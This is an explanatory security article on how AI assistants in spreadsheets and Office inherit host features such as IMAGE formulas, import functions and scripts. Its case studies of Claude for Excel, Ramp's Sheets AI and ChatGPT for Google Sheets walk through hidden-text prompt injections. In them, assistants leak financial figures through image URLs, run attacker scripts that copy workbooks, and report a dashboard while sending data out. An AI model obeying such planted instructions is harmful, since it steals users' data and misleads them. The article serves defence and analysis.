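# Auditing the Host Software Features That an Embedded AI Assistant Inherits

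## How an application's features become an assistant's powers

Software makers now build AI assistants into spreadsheets, mail programs, chat apps and code editors, and each assistant comes with a list of things it may do. In a spreadsheet, that list might contain only writing to cells. But a cell can hold a formula, and Excel has one that loads a picture from the web. Its only required input is the picture's web address, according to Microsoft's help page *IMAGE function*. An assistant that may only write to cells can therefore also make Excel contact a server on the open web, even though nobody gave it a tool for that. *CellShock*, by the security firm PromptArmor, describes how the firm's researchers used this method to take figures out of a financial model through Claude for Excel, Anthropic's add-in. Anthropic has since added a warning about formulas that contact outside servers.

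Here, Excel is the **host application**, the existing program that contains the assistant. The **embedded assistant** is the AI model that reads and acts inside it. The host's maker may supply the assistant, as Microsoft does with Copilot in Excel and Google does with Gemini in Sheets, or a third party may. PromptArmor lists Claude for Excel and ChatGPT for Excel and Google Sheets among the available add-ons. A **declared tool** is an action that developers deliberately gave the assistant, such as "write to a cell" or "edit a file". An **inherited capability**, such as contacting the server, is something the assistant can bring about only because a declared tool triggers a feature of the host.

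Many assistants can also search the web, or reach a mailbox or a ticket system through a connector. These additions carry their own risks, but someone chose to add them, often with misuse in mind, and an administrator can usually find them by name in a menu and switch them off. Claude's web-fetching tool, for instance, works under rules that limit which addresses it may open, so that it cannot easily carry data out. The software developer Simon Willison, who keeps a running list of data-theft attacks on AI systems, recorded in July 2026 that a researcher had found a hole in those rules and that Anthropic had closed it. The rules had failed, but they gave Anthropic a definite place to make the repair. By contrast, Caldesi (2022), in *Insert images in cells with the IMAGE function in Excel*, announced the IMAGE formula on Microsoft's behalf as an answer to users who wanted pictures in their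 inventories, employee dashboards and games. Nobody at Microsoft had much reason in August 2022 to ask what an AI model might put in the formula's image address.

A single flaw can also combine a declared power with an inherited one. In May 2026, Willison described how Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without asking, and how those messages could load outside images when the user opened them. Any list of the assistant's tools would include sending email, but loading images is an ordinary feature of mail programs that the assistant inherits.

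### Instructions in the content, data in the address

Attackers usually get an assistant to put private figures into the address of a picture through **indirect prompt injection**. They hide instructions in content that the assistant will read, and the assistant follows them as if the user had given them. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea. One of its targets was the Bing chatbot in the sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser, which could read whatever page the user had open. Text on the page that was invisible to human readers still steered the model. For an embedded assistant, the instructions might be hidden in a downloaded table, an email or a comment in a shared document.

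The weakness arises because the developer's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's spreadsheet all reach the model as one run of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model cannot reliably tell who wrote which part. Older software had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ran as a database command. Programmers solved it by making the database keep commands and data separate. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that this fix is not available for language models, because they only predict the next token and have no separate channels for commands and data, and so prompt injection may never go away completely.

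Models are getting better at ignoring planted instructions. PromptArmor found the newer of two Claude models much harder to fool than the older one. But this only makes each attack less likely to succeed, and an attacker can keep rephrasing. For this reason, Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, distrusts products that advertise a 95 per cent detection rate, which he calls "very much a failing grade" in web security.

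The other half of the attack is the **outbound request**, any contact that the host makes with an outside server. To load a picture, for example, the program must first send the server the picture's address. An address can also carry other data, such as the search terms that ordinary websites put in it, and whoever runs the server can read every address requested from it. If the address contains a company's profit margin, the server's owner has that figure as soon as the request arrives, whether the server returns a picture, a blank or an error message.

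Microsoft has warned about web beacons for years. Its *Block or unblock external content in Office documents* describes a web beacon as a picture in a workbook or presentation that contacts a hacker's server when someone opens the file. The hacker fixes an ordinary beacon's address in advance, so the beacon can reveal that someone has opened the file but not what that person later types into it. An assistant can write a new address that includes whatever it has just read, which makes the beacon a means of **exfiltration**, the transfer of private data to someone not entitled to it.

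### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Computer security had names for both sides of this problem long before language models. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* lists eight design principles for computers that many people share. The best known is **least privilege**, the principle that every program and every user "should operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job".

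An embedded assistant typically works with its user's permissions. It can read what the user has open, and the host carries out its edits much as it would the user's own. If the user asks it to tidy a column of dates, it needs only access to that column and the right to put plain values in it. But it has access to the whole workbook and, unless someone has restricted it, most of the formula language. Claude can reach only the open workbook, according to Anthropic's *Claude for Excel*, a help page from the product's beta.

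The excess is hard to see because a declared tool such as "write to a cell" sounds like a small privilege, even though it lets the assistant use everything a cell can do. Saltzer and Schroeder acknowledged a related gap in their own paper, which dealt mainly with direct access to information. They saw no obvious conceptual reason to treat indirect access differently, such as when someone asks a database program for the average of figures that the person may not see. They also worked through whether a user named O'Hara could get at a certain file. This requires checking O'Hara's current access, then whether O'Hara could change the file's permissions, and then whether O'Hara could change who may change them. A list of an assistant's declared tools covers only the equivalent of the first check.

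Least privilege can make an assistant less useful, and a spreadsheet assistant that cannot write formulas has little value. But adding up a column doesn't require network access, so a developer could in principle allow arithmetic and block the functions that reach the network. Someone would first have to identify those functions.

The second idea explains how a person without access to something can use someone else's access. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, told a "nearly true story" about a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, at the timesharing company Tymshare. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file in a system directory, so the staff gave it a licence to write to that directory. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory.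 The user had no authority to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite it.

Hardy wrote that the compiler "serves two masters". It held some authority from the user and some from the system, and had no way to specify which it was using when it opened a file. Hardy noted that the code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong later, when somebody added the licence. To notice this at the time, somebody would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. Similarly, IMAGE was a reasonable function until someone gave control of the cells to a program that also reads text from strangers.

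Office had a confused deputy problem before it had AI assistants. On its page about external content, Microsoft describes a workbook whose code accesses a database with the credentials of whoever opens the file, so a hacker without permission to use the database can reach it through a victim who has permission. An embedded assistant adds a second confused deputy, because the model acts on the hacker's text with the user's authority, and the host then acts on the model's formula with the same authority.

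Hardy's remedy was to give the compiler an unforgeable ticket for each file that both identifies the file and authorises writing to it. The compiler could then write debugging output only where the user's own ticket allowed. Confusingly, the technical name for such a ticket is a "capability". An inherited capability is a capability only in the everyday sense of an ability, and it causes trouble because it comes with no ticket.

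David C doubts that any remedy of this kind can fix the model itself. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers a language model "inherently confusable" and recommends limiting what a confused model can do. David C also cites a simple rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. An assistant that had just read a table from an unknown website could then do no more with the workbook than the website's author could, so it couldn't send the user's figures anywhere. The rule is attractive, but it works only if someone knows all the assistant's privileges, including the inherited ones.

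### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

This kind of theft works only if a system has all three parts of what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way of communicating with the outside that could carry the data off.

The first two are nearly always present in a host application, because people keep budgets in spreadsheets and private matters in their mail, and anybody can send an email. The third is a way for data to get out. A developer who has given the assistant no tool for going online may believe there isn't one, but host features often provide it. In the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, data left through links and images that Copilot's interface displayed, according to *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025), which summarises research by Aim Labs. Microsoft fixed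 the flaw. Willison noted in January 2026 that the mail program Superhuman also had a way out through displayed images, in this case from a Google address that the program trusted. Superhuman also issued a fix. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), a report from the security company Cato Networks dated 3 December, describes three more attack chains against Microsoft 365 Copilot. All three are **zero-click**, which means that the victim need not click or approve anything beyond ordinary use.

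These are mostly demonstrations by researchers, some of whom work for firms that sell security products. They show that the routes exist and that vendors took them seriously enough to close them, but not how often criminals use them.

Willison considers the ability to send data out generally the easiest of the three conditions to remove, and most vendors' fixes have taken this approach. Removing it completely is difficult because, as he says, the ways a tool could pass data to the outside are "almost limitless". He was writing about tools that people install deliberately, many of them through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to models. Host features add routes that don't appear in any list of tools.

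The three conditions cover only data theft. *Microsoft Copilot's 'Word worm' still works 144 days after disclosure* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a researcher who hid instructions in a Word document. They made Copilot quietly alter a report and copy the instructions into the finished file, from which they could spread to the next document. Falsifying the report's figures didn't require sending any data out. Meta based its "Agents Rule of Two" on Willison's conditions but designed it to address such harms as well. The rule allows an AI agent no more than two of three properties within a session. The third, in the wording reproduced in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), is that the agent can "change state or communicate externally". Almost any embedded assistant that edits files changes state, so under this stricter test host features affect how much damage the assistant can do more than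 whether it has the third property.

### Features that relied on a person's choice

The security researcher Ari Marzouk, who found more than thirty flaws in AI code editors, said that their makers treat the editor's older features as "inherently safe because they've been there for years" (The Hacker News, 2025). This trust is understandable, because it used to be fairly safe to assume that a person decides to use the feature. Someone who types an image formula knows roughly where the picture comes from and has no reason to put next year's revenue in its web address.

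Microsoft has always treated external content as potentially harmful. Office blocks much of it by default, asks the user whether to enable it, and advises doing so only if the source is trustworthy. The warning tends to appear when someone opens a file, because the danger used to come from other people's files. But when an assistant writes the formulas, a workbook the user has just created can contain an address that a stranger chose. PromptArmor reports that Excel displayed no warning in this situation.

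An **approval prompt** is a dialog that asks the user to allow an action before the assistant carries it out. It returns the choice to the user only if it describes the action's effect. In PromptArmor's first test, the dialog correctly described Claude's action as setting a range of cells but did not mention the server at the other end of the connection.

An inherited capability can also do harm without an attacker. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended least privilege primarily because it limits the damage from "an accident or error", and Greshake and colleagues pointed out that early chatbots had already misbehaved in response to retrieved text that nobody had written to mislead them. Suppose a user asks for a photograph beside each row of a product list that includes several products that are still secret. The assistant writes formulas with guessed addresses on an outside image site, each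 built from the product's name. Each request sends a product name to the site, whether or not a photograph exists. Anthropic advises users to review Claude's changes and to reverse mistakes with Excel's undo command, but undoing the formulas doesn't remove the names from the outside server's log.

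## Spreadsheet formulas that contact the network

Most spreadsheet formulas calculate with figures already in the workbook, but a few fetch data from outside it for everyday purposes. Excel's IMAGE puts a picture from the web into a cell. WEBSERVICE returns data from a web service on the internet or an organisation's internal network, according to Microsoft's *WEBSERVICE function*. Excel also has linked data types, which turn a typed word such as "Microsoft" into a record with the company's location, number of employees and share price. Google Sheets also has an IMAGE function, along with a family of import functions. IMPORTHTML copies a table or list from a web page, IMPORTDATA reads a file of comma-separated values, and IMPORTRANGE brings in cells from another spreadsheet, according to Google.

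The technical limits on these functions do little to keep data secret. WEBSERVICE returns no results on a Mac, and it fails if the address is longer than 2,048 characters, but that is still enough room for a couple of hundred words. IMAGE accepts only https addresses, and the encryption hides the request from outsiders but not from the server's owner.

The import functions can also bring text written by strangers into the sheet. PromptArmor's May 2026 guide *AI in Excel and Google Sheets* lists content from IMPORTHTML and IMPORTXML among the likely sources of untrusted data. The same function can therefore import planted instructions and send out private figures.

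Excel requests the picture as soon as the IMAGE formula is in the cell. In Sheets, IMPORTDATA, IMPORTHTML and IMPORTXML check for updates every hour while the document is open, even if nobody edits it, according to Google's *Learn more about Import functions*. They also fetch again if somebody overwrites a cell with the same formula. An import formula that an assistant writes can therefore keep contacting a server after the user has finished with the assistant, so an audit has to cover the formulas left in the sheet as well as what happens when the assistant writes them.

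### The Claude for Excel case

PromptArmor documented its attack on Claude for Excel on 18 November 2025, during the add-in's private beta. The researchers acted out a common task in which a user builds a financial model in a new workbook, then copies a table of growth statistics from an outside source into a separate sheet to compare the company's growth with the industry's. The table contained instructions that the researchers had hidden by using blue text on a blue background.

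The user then asked Claude to summarise the model against the industry data and create a visualization. The hidden text led Claude to treat an IMAGE formula pointing to the researchers' server as the way to create it. A user who has just asked for a chart expects the assistant to seek permission to add one. The approval prompt was labelled "Add visualization" and requested permission to set a range of cells, but it did not show the formula.

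Once the user approved, Claude summarised the confidential figures, put the summary into the picture's address and wrote the formula into an empty cell. When Excel requested the picture, the server's log recorded revenue projections, cash flow growth and operating margins. The server sent back a single white pixel, which nobody would notice on a white sheet, and Claude told the user that it had inserted a professional financial dashboard.

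In some runs, Claude then accidentally hid the theft. It checked the cell before the picture had loaded, concluded that something had gone wrong, and put an ordinary Excel chart over the cell. The user saw the chart they had asked for and no suspicious formula.

An investigator who looks only at the finished workbook could miss such an attack, so they need a separate record of what happened. Claude for Excel can log its actions in a separate "Claude Log" sheet if the user turns this on, according to Anthropic's help page *Use Claude for Excel* as of June 2026. Enterprise customers can also send a full record of the add-in's activity to their own monitoring systems. Customers on other plans would have to rely on the log sheet and whatever their own networks record.

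PromptArmor sells monitoring for AI products, so it has an interest in alarming results. But Anthropic writes that its own testing also found "edge scenarios" in which someone could manipulate Claude into passing sensitive information to bad actors through formulas. Neither company reports a real victim.

### Why Excel showed no warning

Excel has its own defences against content that contacts outside servers, and none of them interrupted this attack. PromptArmor found that Excel's warning appears to be absent in at least five situations:

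- The user created the workbook locally, on their own device.
- Someone has marked the document as trusted.
- Someone has marked the folder that contains it as trusted.
- The user has already chosen to enable linked data types for the current session.
- The user's settings permanently allow linked data types.

The researchers demonstrated the attack only in the first situation, by opening a blank workbook. Microsoft's documentation supports the two situations that involve trust. According to *Manage active content in Office documents*, files in a trusted location run without any check by the Trust Center, where Office keeps its security settings, and trusted documents open without security prompts for active content.

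Office judges files mainly by where they came from and whether the user has vouched for them, so it can trust a workbook because it is new. Microsoft's *Trusted Locations for Office files* lists "files you create yourself" as an example of files Office can assume are safe. A blank workbook has no sender, and it has no content to check when Excel creates it. In PromptArmor's test, the dangerous text was pasted into a workbook the user had already made, and Claude wrote the formula after that.

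Microsoft's description of the relevant setting suggests that Excel will show a warning. IMAGE falls under the setting for linked data types, which prompts the user by default. Microsoft says that with this option you will "receive a security warning whenever you create linked data types". PromptArmor created an IMAGE formula and saw no warning. Perhaps the warning appears only when a user turns words into records, even though the same setting covers IMAGE. Microsoft's help page for IMAGE says only that users "may" see a message that Excel has turned off access to some images. An administrator can't tell from these pages whether a warning will appear in a given workbook, and would have to test it.

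WEBSERVICE has a separate setting. By default, Excel disables the function and displays a notice when a user opens a workbook that contains it, according to STIG Viewer's *WEBSERVICE Function Notification in Excel must be configured to disable all* (2026), a copy of a rule from a US defence security guide. The guide requires administrators to keep this default because the permissive option allows "information disclosure to third-party web services". The concern is much older than AI assistants, since Tenable's *WEBSERVICE functions must be disabled* reproduces an almost identical rule for Excel 2013.

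WEBSERVICE and IMAGE have different settings, so an administrator who has followed the WEBSERVICE rule has not changed how Excel treats IMAGE. Clicking "Enable Content" on the WEBSERVICE notice also makes the whole workbook a trusted document, which is one of PromptArmor's five situations. If someone clicks it to get a legitimate exchange-rate feed working, an assistant could later add an image formula to that workbook without a warning from Excel.

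### How Google Sheets handles the same problem

Google ties its warning to the formula instead of the file's origin. When somebody first adds or edits an IMPORTHTML, IMPORTXML, IMPORTFEED, IMPORTDATA or IMAGE formula in a spreadsheet, a banner warns that the sheet will be able to exchange data with outside parties. Google says Sheets blocks existing imports until an editor clicks "Allow access". These rules also cover new spreadsheets, which in theory closes the gap that PromptArmor used in Excel.

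However, the banner appears only once per spreadsheet, and a single click covers all of those functions and every address. A financial model that already imports share prices has probably already shown its one warning. If an assistant later writes a formula with a stranger's address, no further banner will appear. One editor's click also removes the banner for all collaborators, so the person who clicked may not be the person using the assistant.

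The decision is also hard to reverse. Google says that users can't withdraw access once given, except by using the version history to restore a copy from before the notice appeared. Refusing can be hard too. In *Unresolvable error message*, a thread on a forum for users of the budgeting spreadsheet Tiller, someone who had not knowingly changed any formulas described a banner whose only options were "Learn more" and "Allow access", and could find no way to refuse. Ignoring the banner keeps the imports blocked, but a user who wants the rest of the sheet to work has a strong incentive to click "Allow access".

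### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic doesn't control Excel's warnings, so it changed what Claude's users see before an edit reaches the cell. According to PromptArmor's *Ramp's Sheets AI Exfiltrates Financials*, Claude for Excel now displays a red warning with the full formula before it inserts one that can cause network traffic. This fixes the fault in the first prompt. Anthropic also publishes a list of the functions that trigger a confirmation.

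PromptArmor retested the add-in after its public beta release on 24 November 2025 and called the new warning "a great step in the right direction", but found that it did not always appear. The researchers suspected that a language model controlled when it appeared. If they were right, the safeguard could make the same kind of mistake as the assistant. Excel's function names are known in advance, so a fixed check in ordinary code could look for them. That would be more predictable, but it would catch only the functions on its list.

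The warning also did not show everything a formula can contain. PromptArmor found that an address could include data in characters that are invisible in the dialog. The researchers also suggested that an attacker might use an address on a reputable site that redirects elsewhere, but they did not report testing this. It probably would not work with IMAGE because, according to Microsoft's documentation, Excel blocks pictures whose address redirects.

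Even after a complete warning, the user has to decide whether to trust the formula. A person who asked for a visualization sees an image formula containing a long web address full of encoded text, and has to judge whether that address is a reasonable source for a chart. A confirmation also can't protect users who don't receive it or don't read it. Anthropic acknowledges that users can let Claude act without checking each step, and warns that Claude might then damage data.

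The public beta also made the more resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5, the default, but users could still choose the older Sonnet 4.5, on which the attack continued to work. The release added file and image uploads to the chat, which gave attackers another place to hide instructions.

To address the remaining risk, Anthropic relies heavily on advising people to use the add-in only with trusted spreadsheets and to avoid downloaded templates, vendor files, collaborative documents and data imports. Following this advice would have prevented PromptArmor's attack, but users who followed it strictly would have to give up much of what the add-in is for. The advice is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the same help page, which suggests using the add-in to fill a template with items from an invoice and to map imported data to a standard format. Invoices come from vendors, and comparing a company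 with its industry normally requires somebody else's data.

### Ramp's Sheets AI

In February 2026, PromptArmor reported to the finance software company Ramp that the assistant in its AI spreadsheet, Sheets AI, did not need the user's approval to insert formulas that contact the network. The test closely followed the earlier one, with a confidential financial model and an imported table of industry statistics, but the hidden text was white on white.

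The user imported a table and asked only for a comparison between the model and the statistics. The assistant built an image formula around the private figures and inserted it, and the figures appeared in the log of the researchers' server. The user never approved the change, whereas the victim in the Claude case had clicked to approve one.

Ramp's security team told PromptArmor that it had resolved the issue on 16 March 2026. PromptArmor's account does not describe the change, so outsiders can't tell whether Ramp added an approval prompt, stopped the assistant from writing such formulas, or restricted what the spreadsheet itself may fetch. Ramp could have done any of these because it makes both the spreadsheet and the assistant. Anthropic has fewer choices because it makes an add-in for Excel, so it can control what its assistant writes but not what Excel does afterwards.

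According to PromptArmor, an add-on called GPT for Excel and Sheets asks for permission once per session and can then make further edits. This spares the user repeated dialogs, but the user approves most of the formulas before the assistant has written them.

### A flaw in Excel itself

In the Claude and Ramp cases, the spreadsheet worked as designed. The problem Microsoft disclosed on 10 March 2026 as CVE-2026-26144 was instead a programming error in Excel. A **CVE** is a uniquely numbered entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

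The error is cross-site scripting, a long-familiar flaw in web software. A program puts outside text into a web page without first making it harmless, so the page treats part of the text as code. The usual result is that an attacker's script runs where it shouldn't. Here, Microsoft warned that an attacker could "potentially cause Copilot Agent mode to exfiltrate data via unintended network egress", according to GCVE's *MSRC_CVE-2026-26144* (2026), a vulnerability database's copy of the advisory. Agent mode is where Copilot carries out multi-step tasks. Microsoft called the possible attack zero-click.

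Microsoft has not explained how the script and the assistant interact, or whether the model has to read any planted instructions. Some accounts added details that Microsoft's advisory does not support. *Zero‑click excel bug weaponizes Copilot for data disclosure* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, suggested that Copilot might trigger the script by processing a file through a preview pane, but the advisory states that the Preview Pane is not an attack vector.

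The remedy is also simpler than in the other two cases. On the day of the announcement, Microsoft released an update for Microsoft 365 Apps for Enterprise that fixes the flaw. No update can fix IMAGE, because it has no error to correct. For organisations that couldn't update at once, *CVE-2026-26144*, a page by the patching software seller Action1, suggested restricting outbound traffic from Office programs, monitoring Excel's network requests and limiting Agent mode.

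Published ratings of the flaw's severity vary widely. Most use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which turns a set of judgements about a flaw into a number from 0 to 10. Microsoft's judgements give 7.5. Those of NIST, the US standards institute that runs the National Vulnerability Database, give 4.7. The record in GCVE (2026) contains both, and they differ on three points:

| | Microsoft | NIST |
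|---|---|---|
| Does the victim have to do something? | No | Yes |
| Does the harm spread beyond the flawed component? | No | Yes |
| Loss of confidentiality | High | Low |
| Exploitability sub-score | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| Impact sub-score | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| Base score | 7.5 (High) | 4.7 (Medium) |

The base score is mainly the sum of the two sub-scores. Microsoft's add up to 7.5 and NIST's to about 4.2. Because NIST judged that the harm spreads beyond the flawed component, the formula multiplies NIST's unrounded sum by 1.08 and rounds up, which gives 4.7.

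The record does not include NIST's reasons, but its choices look typical for a cross-site scripting flaw. In such attacks, the victim usually has to open something, the damage occurs in the browser rather than on the flawed server, and the script obtains limited information. The CVE's short public description also mentions only scripting and disclosure over a network. Microsoft mentions Copilot in the advisory's questions and answers. NIST probably rated the scripting error itself, while Microsoft rated what the error could lead to in a program with an assistant inside it. If so, much of the gap between the two scores comes from the assistant.

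Microsoft rates the flaw "Critical" on its own severity scale, which is separate from the numerical score, but Action1 lists the 7.5 with the label "Important". *CVE-2026-26144*, a page by the security research company STAR Labs, lists NIST's 4.7 beside Microsoft's "Critical" and a "temporal" score of 6.5. A temporal score adjusts the base score for factors such as the availability of a fix and can only lower it, so the 6.5 must be based on Microsoft's 7.5.

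These numbers don't measure how likely an attack is. When Microsoft published the advisory, it knew of no exploitation and considered it unlikely. A separate statistical forecast in the GCVE record, dated 29 October 2026, put the probability of exploitation over a 30-day period at about 1.3 per cent.

### What administrators can switch off

PromptArmor advises organisations to restrict linked data types, and other Excel content that can make network requests, for all their users. The Trust Center has a setting for the formula that sends the data out. PromptArmor argues in its later guide that older controls such as the Trust Center "do not apply because the dangerous content is just text", but this is true only of the planted instructions, not of the formula.

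Excel can enable all linked data types, prompt the user about them, or disable them. Disabling them also blocks IMAGE, and the affected cells show #BLOCKED! instead of the picture. The block applies whoever wrote the formula, so a company that uses it to contain an assistant also removes the pictures from its staff's inventories and the share prices from their models. Microsoft tells users who see the error how to restore prompts or enable everything, though it advises against enabling everything. Users can therefore undo the block unless an administrator has locked the setting.

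A broader switch in Office turns off all online content in Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook together, according to Office Watch, a site for users of Microsoft's software. Turning off online content in Word can therefore cause errors in Excel's share and currency data, and users cannot exempt a single program or service.

Blocking linked data types does not block WEBSERVICE, data connections, links to other workbooks or Dynamic Data Exchange (an older method of passing data between programs), which Excel controls through separate settings. By default, Excel does not start other programs through Dynamic Data Exchange. Microsoft warns that if a user changes this, Excel can start them and allow data to be sent out. An assistant's maker could apply a narrower restriction than any of these settings by preventing the assistant from writing network formulas while still letting people type their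 own.

Google lets administrators restrict destinations instead of whole features. Google (2024) introduced an **allowlist**, a list of destinations that users may reach without further checks, for scripts and import functions in Sheets, citing the risk of data exfiltration. According to Google's *Allow only certain external connections for Apps Script and Sheets*, Sheets functions can send data to any address if no allowlist is set. A company can use the list to allow its usual data suppliers and block everyone else. The list holds up to 1,000 entries, and each can cover a whole site or only part of it.

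This disrupts users less than a complete block, but it takes work to set up. Google advises administrators to review the log of addresses that their organisation's sheets and scripts have contacted over the past six months, and to add the legitimate ones to the allowlist before turning the restriction on. Otherwise, spreadsheets that rely on those addresses will start to return errors. Only some paid editions include the feature. An allowlisted address is only as safe as the site it leads to, as the Superhuman case showed. Google's banner covers IMAGE as well as the import functions, but neither the announcement nor the help page for the allowlist mentions IMAGE, so administrators would need to test whether the list restricts it too.

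## Macros and scripts

A formula can contact the network only in the way its designers fixed. IMAGE, for example, can only fetch a picture. A macro or document script is a small program that works on a document. It can repeat a step on every sheet and choose its next step based on the result. Desktop versions of Excel include Visual Basic for Applications (VBA), a language for writing such programs. *Office Scripts v VBA*, published by ICAEW, the accountancy body for England and Wales, describes VBA as the backbone of Excel automation since the mid-1990s. Excel also has Office Scripts, a newer system that works on the web and the desktop. Google's counterpart is Apps Script.

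The harm a script can do depends on whose permissions it uses. A VBA macro has the same security clearance as Excel, which gives it full access to the user's desktop, according to Microsoft's *Differences between Office Scripts and VBA macros*. It can therefore affect files and programs unrelated to the workbook. Microsoft adds that VBA has no convenient way to contact the internet, but an attacker can still do so with more effort.

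An Office Script can access the workbook but not the rest of the machine. It can call a limited set of web services, but Microsoft doesn't give it the user's authentication tokens, which show online services who has signed in, so it can't use them to fetch the user's other files. PromptArmor makes Office Scripts sound more powerful, writing that they and Apps Script both run "with the user's identity" and can sometimes make calls outside the document. The two descriptions are probably compatible, because a script can act for the user inside the workbook without being able to sign in anywhere else.

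### Macro viruses and the defences against them

Macro viruses became a common problem in the 1990s. An infected document carried a program that could run when somebody opened the document and copy itself into others. To make self-replicating code harder to build, Microsoft Office by default denies other programs access to the VBA object model, the interface through which one piece of code can write another.

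Most of the other defences depend on where a file came from. When someone saves a download or an email attachment, Windows adds a hidden label, the Mark of the Web. If a marked file contained macros, Office used to show a banner with an "Enable Content" button, so a single click could run a stranger's program. In 2022, Microsoft replaced this banner with one that has no such button. The change reached some preview users in April. Windows Central's *Microsoft Office will block macros from the web by default* reported that, after a pause, Microsoft planned to resume the rollout on 27 July.

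Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* describes the order in which Office checks a file marked as coming from the internet. The file's macros run if it is in a trusted location, or if they have a digital signature from a publisher that the computer trusts. Otherwise, the organisation's policy decides. If there is no policy, Office lets the macros run only if the user enabled them in that file before blocking became the default.

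The block has gaps even for ordinary macros. It applies only to Office on Windows, and users can still remove the mark in the file's properties. Some files never receive the mark, including workbooks that users open from a SharePoint site with "Open in Desktop App" and files that OneDrive's sync program downloads. Microsoft warns that anyone who can add files to a SharePoint site could add one with macros.

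### Why checks on a file's origin miss the assistant's scripts

Excel showed no warning about Claude's image formula in a workbook that the user had created. Macro checks based on a file's origin can also miss untrusted content in such a workbook, because pasting in a stranger's table doesn't add a Mark of the Web. If an assistant then follows instructions hidden in the table and writes a script, Office will already have checked the file, and Windows will have had nothing to label because the script didn't arrive in its own file.

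A macro virus had to be in the document when the victim opened it, but, as PromptArmor points out, anyone with permission to edit a file can plant instructions in any cell at any time after its creation. Signatures don't solve this problem either, because an add-on from a well-known company may be what starts the script. The add-on's signature would be genuine, but it would show only who made the add-on, not whose instructions the model was following.

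Controls that don't depend on origin should work better. An administrator can block all VBA macros or allow only signed ones, and a macro that an assistant has just written would normally be unsigned. The restriction on the VBA object model should also stop an assistant running outside Excel from writing macros, unless the user has granted access. Microsoft introduced this restriction to hinder viruses, but it applies to legitimate programs too.

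However, Microsoft concedes that the options for VBA make it hard to isolate "a single bad actor". It is equally hard to block macros written by an AI assistant while allowing those written by an accountant. The options also don't cover Office Scripts, which administrators can switch on or off for the whole organisation or allow for one group of users. None of these controls applies to Google Sheets.

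### The ChatGPT for Google Sheets case

OpenAI's add-on for Google Sheets puts ChatGPT in a sidebar, where it can build, explain and edit spreadsheets. On 22 April 2026, its Google Workspace Marketplace listing showed four permissions that users had to grant at installation. Two concerned the user's email address and personal information. The third let ChatGPT read and change spreadsheets that had the add-on installed, and the fourth let it show and run outside web content in Google's sidebars and pop-up prompts.

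None of the four mentions scripts that the model writes or runs. The listing told users to watch for unintended edits.

The security firm PromptArmor's *ChatGPT for Google Sheets Exfiltrates Workbooks*, published on 27 May 2026, describes an attack on the add-on, which had more than 185,000 downloads at the time. In the demonstration, a user working on a financial model imported a sheet of outside data that contained instructions in white text. When the user asked ChatGPT to help integrate the data, the instructions led it to run an outside script that the researchers controlled. The script used the permissions that the user had granted to the add-on.

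The script first sent the financial model to the researchers' server. That workbook happened to contain a link to a budgeting spreadsheet, which the script found and took too. It continued in this way until it had taken 12 workbooks, starting from one poisoned sheet. Unlike the image formulas in the Claude and Ramp cases, which sent out only what the assistant had already put into the address, the script could search the stolen data for more to steal without further help from the assistant.

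It is unclear how the script reached the other workbooks. The permission's wording suggests that the add-on could manage only spreadsheets in which someone had installed it, so a user who read it carefully could reasonably have expected the add-on not to access other workbooks. PromptArmor doesn't say which permission the script used, or whether the add-on counted as installed in all 12.

Users could turn off "Apply edits automatically" to approve ChatGPT's edits before it made them, but the attack still worked. A commenter on the discussion site Hacker News pointed out that stealing data doesn't edit the sheet, but argued that running a script with access to files and the internet should require permission too. PromptArmor found that the attacker's scripts could also change workbooks, so the setting apparently covered edits that ChatGPT made in the usual way but not the same edits made by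 a script.

The stop button in the sidebar had a similar gap, because clicking it didn't halt a script that had already started. Perhaps it interrupted only the model, which had nothing left to do once the script was running. A user who noticed something wrong and clicked "stop" could therefore think the danger had passed while the script kept copying workbooks.

PromptArmor also used scripts to cover the ChatGPT sidebar with an imitation it controlled. The imitation could record everything the user typed, edit the sheet much as the real assistant would, and ask the user to sign in to OpenAI again or reconnect other apps. A second version used a pop-up window to ask for passwords. Any add-on with a sidebar has an ordinary reason to request permission to show web content there, but an attacker who can run scripts through the add-on can use that permission to show a fake sidebar.

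Another Hacker News commenter argued that the attack manipulated the user, not ChatGPT, because the user in the demonstration had told ChatGPT to follow the step-by-step workflow in the imported sheet. The objection is partly right. PromptArmor calls the request benign, but the user did ask ChatGPT to treat a stranger's text as instructions, and a narrower request might not have triggered the attack. However, suppliers often send data with notes on how to use it, and someone who agrees to follow those notes when updating a spreadsheet model has not agreed to run a program that copies 12 workbooks.

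PromptArmor reported a demonstration, not an attack on real customers. OpenAI did not dispute the finding.

### OpenAI's fix and its limits

After PromptArmor published its findings, a member of OpenAI's security team replied on Hacker News that the company's disclosure process had missed the report. The team member said that ChatGPT could no longer write Apps Script in the add-on, and that this change "should eliminate the risk" for the people who use it. The company was also re-evaluating its sandboxing, which isolates running code from everything else, and planned to review similar functions in its other products.

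Removing an ability protects users more reliably than warning them about it. Anthropic's red warning about network formulas helps only if it appears and the user judges the formula correctly. If the assistant cannot produce scripts, the protection holds even when planted text fools the model or the user doesn't read the dialog.

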